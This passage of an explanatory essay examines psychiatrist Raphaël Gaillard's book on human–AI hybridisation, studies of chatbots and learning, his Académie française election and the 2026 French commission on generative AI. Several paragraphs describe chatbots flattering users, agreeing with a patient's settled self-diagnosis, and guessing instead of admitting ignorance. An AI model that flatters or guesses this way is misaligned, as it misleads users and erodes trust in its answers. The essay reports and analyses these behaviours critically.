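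Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for longer-term effects in ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require manipulating a graph on screen. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27 per cent relative to graph problems. Ten-year-olds showed no detectable change. The difference disappeared in supervised tests, which suggests that students had not simply become faster.

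Their learning also seems to have suffered. On supervised questions assigned at random, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems. If 75 in 100 students used to get a question right, about 69 would do so after such a fall. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 2 to 44 per cent. The researchers also inferred the use of AI from the timing and did not observe it directly. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, the company behind ALEKS.

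Other studies of AI and learning have had mixed results. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study of 26,811 Chinese secondary students whose homework scores rose but whose closed-book exam scores fell after they adopted AI. It also describes an experiment that detected no later loss of skill. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) reports that a purpose-built AI tutor in undergraduate physics produced larger immediate gains than active-learning classes.

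The experiment most relevant to Gaillard's hypothesis had high school students study texts for a comprehension test three days later. *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software* (2025) reports that students who took notes, with or without a chatbot, did better than those who only asked the chatbot questions. Writing therefore helped them learn at the time, but the result does not show that years of earlier reading would have protected the students who took no notes. The college students in the ALEKS study were presumably much better readers than the ten-year-olds but still cut their study time, no doubt partly because they had freer access to chatbots.

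### A body, emotions and hallucinations

Gaillard also defends human reading and writing by pointing to what AI lacks. Ory quotes him as saying that the problem with AI is that it lacks a body, not a soul. Human emotions involve the heart, the gut and hormones, and a language model has none of these. According to Futuribles, Gaillard thinks emotions are important for creativity, and that the poems, images and music AI produces therefore arouse no emotion in us.

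He uses the same absence to explain why chatbots make things up. In psychiatry, ideo-affective dissociation is a mismatch between the thoughts a person expresses and the emotions that should go with them, as when a patient laughs while describing a death. According to Futuribles, Gaillard links this dissociation to schizophrenia and hallucinations, and compares chatbots' absurd answers to hallucinations that come from a similar imbalance.

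The comparison does not work well. A mismatch between thoughts and emotions requires both, and Gaillard himself says AI has no emotions. Hallucinating also means perceiving something that isn't there, often a voice, and a chatbot that invents a book title has not misperceived anything. Confabulation, a word Futuribles also uses, is closer, since some patients with memory damage fill the gaps with invented recollections and believe them. La Vie des idées (2025) recalls that in the 1960s the philosopher Gilbert Simondon was already criticising the habit of treating machines as doubles of human beings. Giving a chatbot a psychiatric diagnosis comes close to doing that.

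Another, simpler explanation for the errors is that training teaches a model to produce likely text, and an invented title can look as likely as a real one. In 2025 researchers at OpenAI added that most tests of AI give no credit for answering "I don't know", so developers who aim for high scores end up with models that guess. Developers can reduce the errors by letting a model look things up or by rewarding it for answering "I don't know". Neither measure gives the model emotions, so a lack of emotion is unlikely to be the main cause.

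Gaillard's claim about poetry is easier to test, because readers can judge poems without knowing who wrote them. In 2024 Brian Porter and Édouard Machery asked 1,634 readers to distinguish poems by ten poets, including Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson and Sylvia Plath, from imitations by ChatGPT. The readers were right 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance. In a second experiment, 696 readers rated the AI poems higher for qualities such as rhythm and beauty. Porter and Machery suggest that non-specialists preferred them because they were simpler and conveyed a mood or an emotion more directly.

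The results make it hard to maintain that AI poetry arouses no emotion at all, although a reader can call a poem beautiful without feeling moved, and experts might have judged differently. Gaillard could draw a better argument from another finding, that readers gave a poem lower ratings when the researchers told them it came from AI, whether or not it did. People seem to care whether somebody lived through what a poem describes, which a poet needs a body to do.

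### The humanities, schools and medical training

Gaillard thinks a human presence matters in medicine too. He told Le Quotidien du Médecin that AI now simulates empathy very convincingly, but that a good doctor also has to make sense of a patient's life as a story, in a meeting between two people. Ory quotes the book's claim that every good psychiatrist is a good reader. Gaillard wants to give the humanities back their place in education and to bring back *instituteur*, the old French word for a primary-school teacher, which the state began replacing in 1990 with a title meaning "schools professor".

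He also suggested to Premer, more practically, that pupils do more tests in class and less work at home, and that teachers assess how a pupil's thinking develops instead of the finished presentation, which too often comes from an AI. The ALEKS results give some support to supervised work, but they also suggest that supervised exams would not be enough, since the students apparently fell behind earlier, while studying. Assessing the stages of the work addresses this more directly, although a chatbot can also produce a plausible rough draft.

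In medical training, Gaillard mainly criticises the multiple-choice exam, because it lets students tick what is true without ranking or organising it, even though some causes of chest pain are more urgent than others. He wants medical schools to define a minimum of knowledge that doctors must absorb before they rely on AI. The exam format is better than he suggests, since a good question can test which cause a student would rule out first, but it cannot make the student construct an answer. His argument for a solid base of medical knowledge is convincing without any analogy to ChatGPT, but it is hard to reconcile with his view that the content of reading is unimportant.

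Gaillard welcomes narrative medicine, which uses reading and writing to teach medical students to listen to patients' stories. But he considers it a sign of failure that they need it, because medical schools have selected students who no longer have this skill. He would accept television series as training material and thinks conversations with ChatGPT can also help. He also wants students to relearn how to write up a case, because writing organises what they know and AI systems will depend on the quality of those notes.

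## How the book was received, and Gaillard's public role since

The two people who responded most fully to *L'Homme augmenté*, a reviewer for Futuribles and Pascal Ory, both especially admired its case for reading, but neither asked how it could be tested. The reviewer, in a piece published on 27 March 2024, called part three the most original. Ory, welcoming Gaillard into the Académie française in 2025, told him that everything becomes clear once the book reaches its central hypothesis.

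### Reviews and signs of interest

The Futuribles reviewer considered Gaillard well placed to judge Musk's plans, because a psychiatrist knows how brains go wrong, and recommended the book to anyone interested in or alarmed by AI. The review contains almost no criticism, but two of its judgements are hard to reconcile with its own summary. The reviewer describes the idea that books were humanity's great hybridisation as original, yet traces it to Plato. Only Gaillard's use of the idea, as a preparation for AI, is new. The reviewer also finds the ending rather optimistic, shortly after reporting that Gaillard foresees an epidemic of mental disorders. The optimism makes sense only if reading protects people against that epidemic, and the review gives no reason to think it does.

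Pascal Couchepin wrote about the book in his column for the Swiss magazine Le Regard Libre on 1 May 2024. He opened by noting that the merging of humans and machines is a nightmare for some people and an opportunity for others, and he praised Gaillard for treating the subject calmly and humanistically. Local interest may have played a part, since Gaillard also has Swiss nationality and his father comes from Valais, Couchepin's canton.

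Doctors showed interest too. Le Quotidien du Médecin interviewed Gaillard after his election to the Académie, and the Faculty of Health at Sorbonne University, where he is not a professor, invited him to lecture on the book's subject on 9 January 2025. Neither was a review of the book. The interviewer pressed him on whether machines that simulate empathy make doctors less valuable and whether medicine might become less human. After he predicted that augmentation would make mental disorders more frequent, the interviewer asked about the invention of writing.

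No review has come to light in Le Monde, Le Figaro, L'Express, Le Point, La Croix, Philosophie magazine or the psychiatric journals. Some may well exist, since many newspaper archives are open only to subscribers. PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy, lists no work that cites the book, but it would seldom list citations of a French essay by a psychiatrist anyway. It is also unclear how French transhumanists and critics of technology reacted. Transhumanists could question whether augmentation must bring so much mental illness, and critics of technology whether hybridisation is inevitable.

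All the known responses are favourable, but none comes from a specialist in brain implants, AI or the statistics of mental illness. They are decent evidence that educated general readers found the book clear and timely. They don't show whether experts accept its predictions, because none of the respondents tested any of them.

### The Académie française

The Académie elected Gaillard on 25 April 2024, which made him its youngest member. He told Le Quotidien du Médecin that the honour went to medicine as a whole, and that it perhaps reflected a growing awareness of what neuroscience and AI mean for humanity. He also offered a more practical explanation, that the members' first task is to write a dictionary and doctors are used to technical words from many fields.

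Ory gave a different reason for the election. He told Gaillard that the Académie was receiving him as a doctor who knows how to write, not as the head of a department at Sainte-Anne. He counted fifteen doctors before Gaillard, beginning with a founding member in 1634, and pointed out that France has separate academies for science and for medicine. The Académie had already given Gaillard's first book a prize in 2022. The election honours Gaillard's writing and is not evidence for the predictions about brains in *L'Homme augmenté*.

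Ory spoke at a ceremony where the speaker is expected to praise the newcomer. He called the book extremely urgent and more ambitious than Gaillard's first, and described the two as close to masterstrokes. He hoped that Gaillard would next attempt a political and historical analysis, and suggested a psychological portrait of the occupant of the White House and of Elon Musk. He also said that social networks feed people nothing but certainties, and applied to them Humpty Dumpty's question about who is to be master.

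This politely pointed out a gap. Gaillard asks how a person can merge successfully with AI, but the answer depends partly on who owns the AI and what they want from its users. Ory also mentioned that Gaillard was working on a third book, about how uncertainty affects the mind and leads people to adopt beliefs to reduce it.

### The commission on generative AI

Gaillard's next public work was a political report by nine people. On 20 February 2026 the French minister for AI and digital affairs, Anne Le Hénanff, asked a public advisory council to set up a commission on the dangers of generative AI, systems that produce text, images or sound. The Conseil de l'IA et du numérique's *Protéger sans empêcher* ("Protecting without preventing") summarises the commission's report and lists its members. Gaillard co-chaired the commission with Amine Benyamina, an addiction psychiatrist, and Serena Villata,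 a computer scientist who studies propaganda and online hate. The other six members included a neuropsychologist, an economist and two law professors.

The commission held 55 hearings with doctors, researchers, companies, regulators and child protection groups. President Macron received its report, which has the same title as the summary, on 10 November 2026. The Élysée's *Remise du rapport de la Commission d’experts « IA générative et vulnérabilités »* (2026) put the number of generative AI users in France early that year at 33 million, a little under half the population.

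The commission reached three main findings:

- Individual users run up a "cognitive debt" as they hand over thinking, expression and decisions. They may also become emotionally dependent on chatbots, and AI makes online abuse cheaper, especially fake sexual images of women.
- The same weaknesses can spread to society through biased models, manipulated information and elections. In the 2026 municipal elections, 16 per cent of the French used generative AI to help them decide how to vote.
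- An "economy of cognition" may be emerging, in which companies earn money from people's thinking as they already do from their attention.

Some of the figures behind these findings should be read with caution. In its summary, the council says MIT researchers found a 55 per cent fall in "cognitive amplitude" when people write with a chatbot. This figure appears to come from the essay-writing experiment behind the phrase "cognitive debt", in which the researchers also measured electrical activity through the scalp. Weaker signals between brain regions during an easier task do not mean that a person has lost half of her ability to think. The council also says that 73 per cent of the French get information through generative AI, which is hard to reconcile with 33 million users unless it includes people who read the AI answers that search engines now display.

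### What the commission recommends

The most far-reaching of the 18 recommendations would require companies to have consumer chatbots assessed by experts from several disciplines before putting them on the market. According to Le Fil IA's *Pour rester en France, ChatGPT et Gemini pourraient devoir passer un examen* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article by the technology site 01net, the assessment is modelled on the approval of medicines. Chatbots would also have to pass it to stay on the market, and professional tools would be exempt.

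The comparison with medicines is only partly helpful. A drug company tests a fixed substance against a particular disease, whereas developers alter a chatbot every few weeks and people use it for everything from recipes to grief. An assessor could measure within days how often a chatbot flatters its users or gives a child dangerous instructions, but a gradual loss of skill might take years to appear, and by then the developer would have replaced the model many times. France would also have difficulty acting alone, because the European Union's AI Act limits the extra conditions a member state can impose on AI systems sold across the common market.

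The exemption for professional tools does not account for a danger Gaillard himself had stressed for doctors, since a hospital's diagnostic assistant could weaken their base of knowledge as easily as a consumer chatbot could.

The commission also wants strict limits, from the design stage, on flattery and on features that make a chatbot seem human. Chatbots flatter because developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. A regulator could test for flattery by asking a chatbot the same factual question several times, giving the supposed user a different opinion each time, and checking whether the answer changes.

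It is less clear how strict the limits should be. Xinhua's *France : des experts recommandent de mieux encadrer l'IA générative* (2026) describes controls on excessive flattery and humanlike design, meant to stop companies exploiting psychological weaknesses for profit. The CNRS's *IA : tous vulnérables*, an interview with its own researcher Villata, presents the report as a call to remove all emotional bias from the algorithms. A ban on excess would still allow friendly chatbots, but somebody would have to decide what counts as excessive. Removing every emotional element would be easier to state, but would probably make chatbots less useful to people who want a patient tutor.

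For minors, the commission recommends a high level of protection on any system they can reach, including the blocking of dangerous requests. The Élysée's announcement mentions AI companions and toys as well as chatbots, so the concern extends to very young children. The argument for special treatment is that minors' brains are still developing, and the council adds that 92 per cent of adolescents say they spend more time on these tools than they would like. Filters would deal with the worst answers but would do little to stop children from using a safe, accurate assistant to do their homework for them.

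Other recommendations are to give authorities and approved researchers access to data on how companies train their models and make money from them, set up a rapid response to AI-driven disinformation, take stronger action against AI-generated sexual abuse images, and teach everyone about AI from an early age.

### Gaillard's own warning

On the day Macron received the report, Gaillard told AFP that the first issue was cognitive weakening (*affaiblissement cognitif*), which he said affected everybody, not only the young. He also warned that chatbots were becoming sources of information of uncertain quality, which could weaken democracy, and that emotional relationships with them could replace human contact.

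The commission's report covers all these subjects, but Gaillard put some of them more bluntly. In their first chapter, Benyamina, Gaillard and colleagues discuss educational benefits, which they say depend on a tool's design and the setting in which people use it. Gaillard attached no such condition to his remark in Blick about delegated skills. The report's more qualified position fits the evidence better, since volunteers who had asked a chatbot for hints did about as well later as people who had worked without it.

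The same difference appears in how they discuss the way AI companies make money. Benyamina and colleagues describe the business models of generative AI as still under construction, and treat advertising as a trend to watch. Gaillard's remark that chatbots have no intention except to keep people online fairly describes an app funded by advertising. It fits a fixed-price subscription less well, because each extra conversation adds to the company's computing costs but not its revenue.

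### From implants to everyday chatbots

Between 2024 and 2026 Gaillard's public emphasis moved from strong to weak hybridisation. The book starts with implants, and the organisers of the January 2025 lecture still advertised it with the example of a paralysed man who can walk and transmit his thoughts. The headings of the commission's first two chapters do not mention implants. Those chapters cover chatbots, companions, toys, fake images, news and public services. Part of the change reflects the commission's task, since the government had asked it about generative AI in public use, so the change does not show that Gaillard has given up his forecast about implants.

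Mental health is still central, as is the belief that people should learn before they delegate. Gaillard applied this belief to medical students in 2024 and now applies it to the whole population. The commission's title also fits the book's aim of making hybridisation succeed rather than preventing it. Inequality is still a concern too, though the book focused on interfaces that only a few people can afford, while the commission focuses on people whom online public services leave behind.

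His account of the danger changed more. In 2024 Gaillard expected mental illness to increase because technology would make the brain more powerful, but in 2026 he warned that technology weakens people's own minds. Both can be true, because someone may accomplish more with a chatbot while becoming less capable without it. But in that case the 2024 argument no longer explains why chatbots should cause mental illness, since the user's brain has not become more powerful. Emotional dependence and isolation are a more direct explanation, and they do not require a theory about the brain's complexity.

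Gaillard also sounds more worried now about chatbots as a source of information. In the 2024 interview he called patients who bring their doctors information from the internet and ChatGPT "augmented". He said this was correcting, or even reversing, the imbalance of knowledge between patients and doctors, and that doctors would have to learn to put sometimes contradictory information in order. By 2026 he was warning that nobody guarantees the quality of such information. Chatbots' flattery makes the problem worse, since a patient who has already settled on a diagnosis may get agreement instead of a correction. This concern is close to the subject of his planned third book, the beliefs people adopt to escape uncertainty.

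The remedy has shifted from culture towards law. A person or a school can take up reading without waiting for anyone else, whereas the commission holds that the burden of protection should not fall on users or the people around them. Its programme of AI education is closer to the book, although learning how a chatbot works is different from reading Flaubert. According to Le Fil IA, Gaillard warned that without political decisions people would have to endure the consequences. The day before the report arrived, Macron had spoken of banning AI wherever it endangers children, but two days after receiving it he had not announced which recommendations he would adopt.
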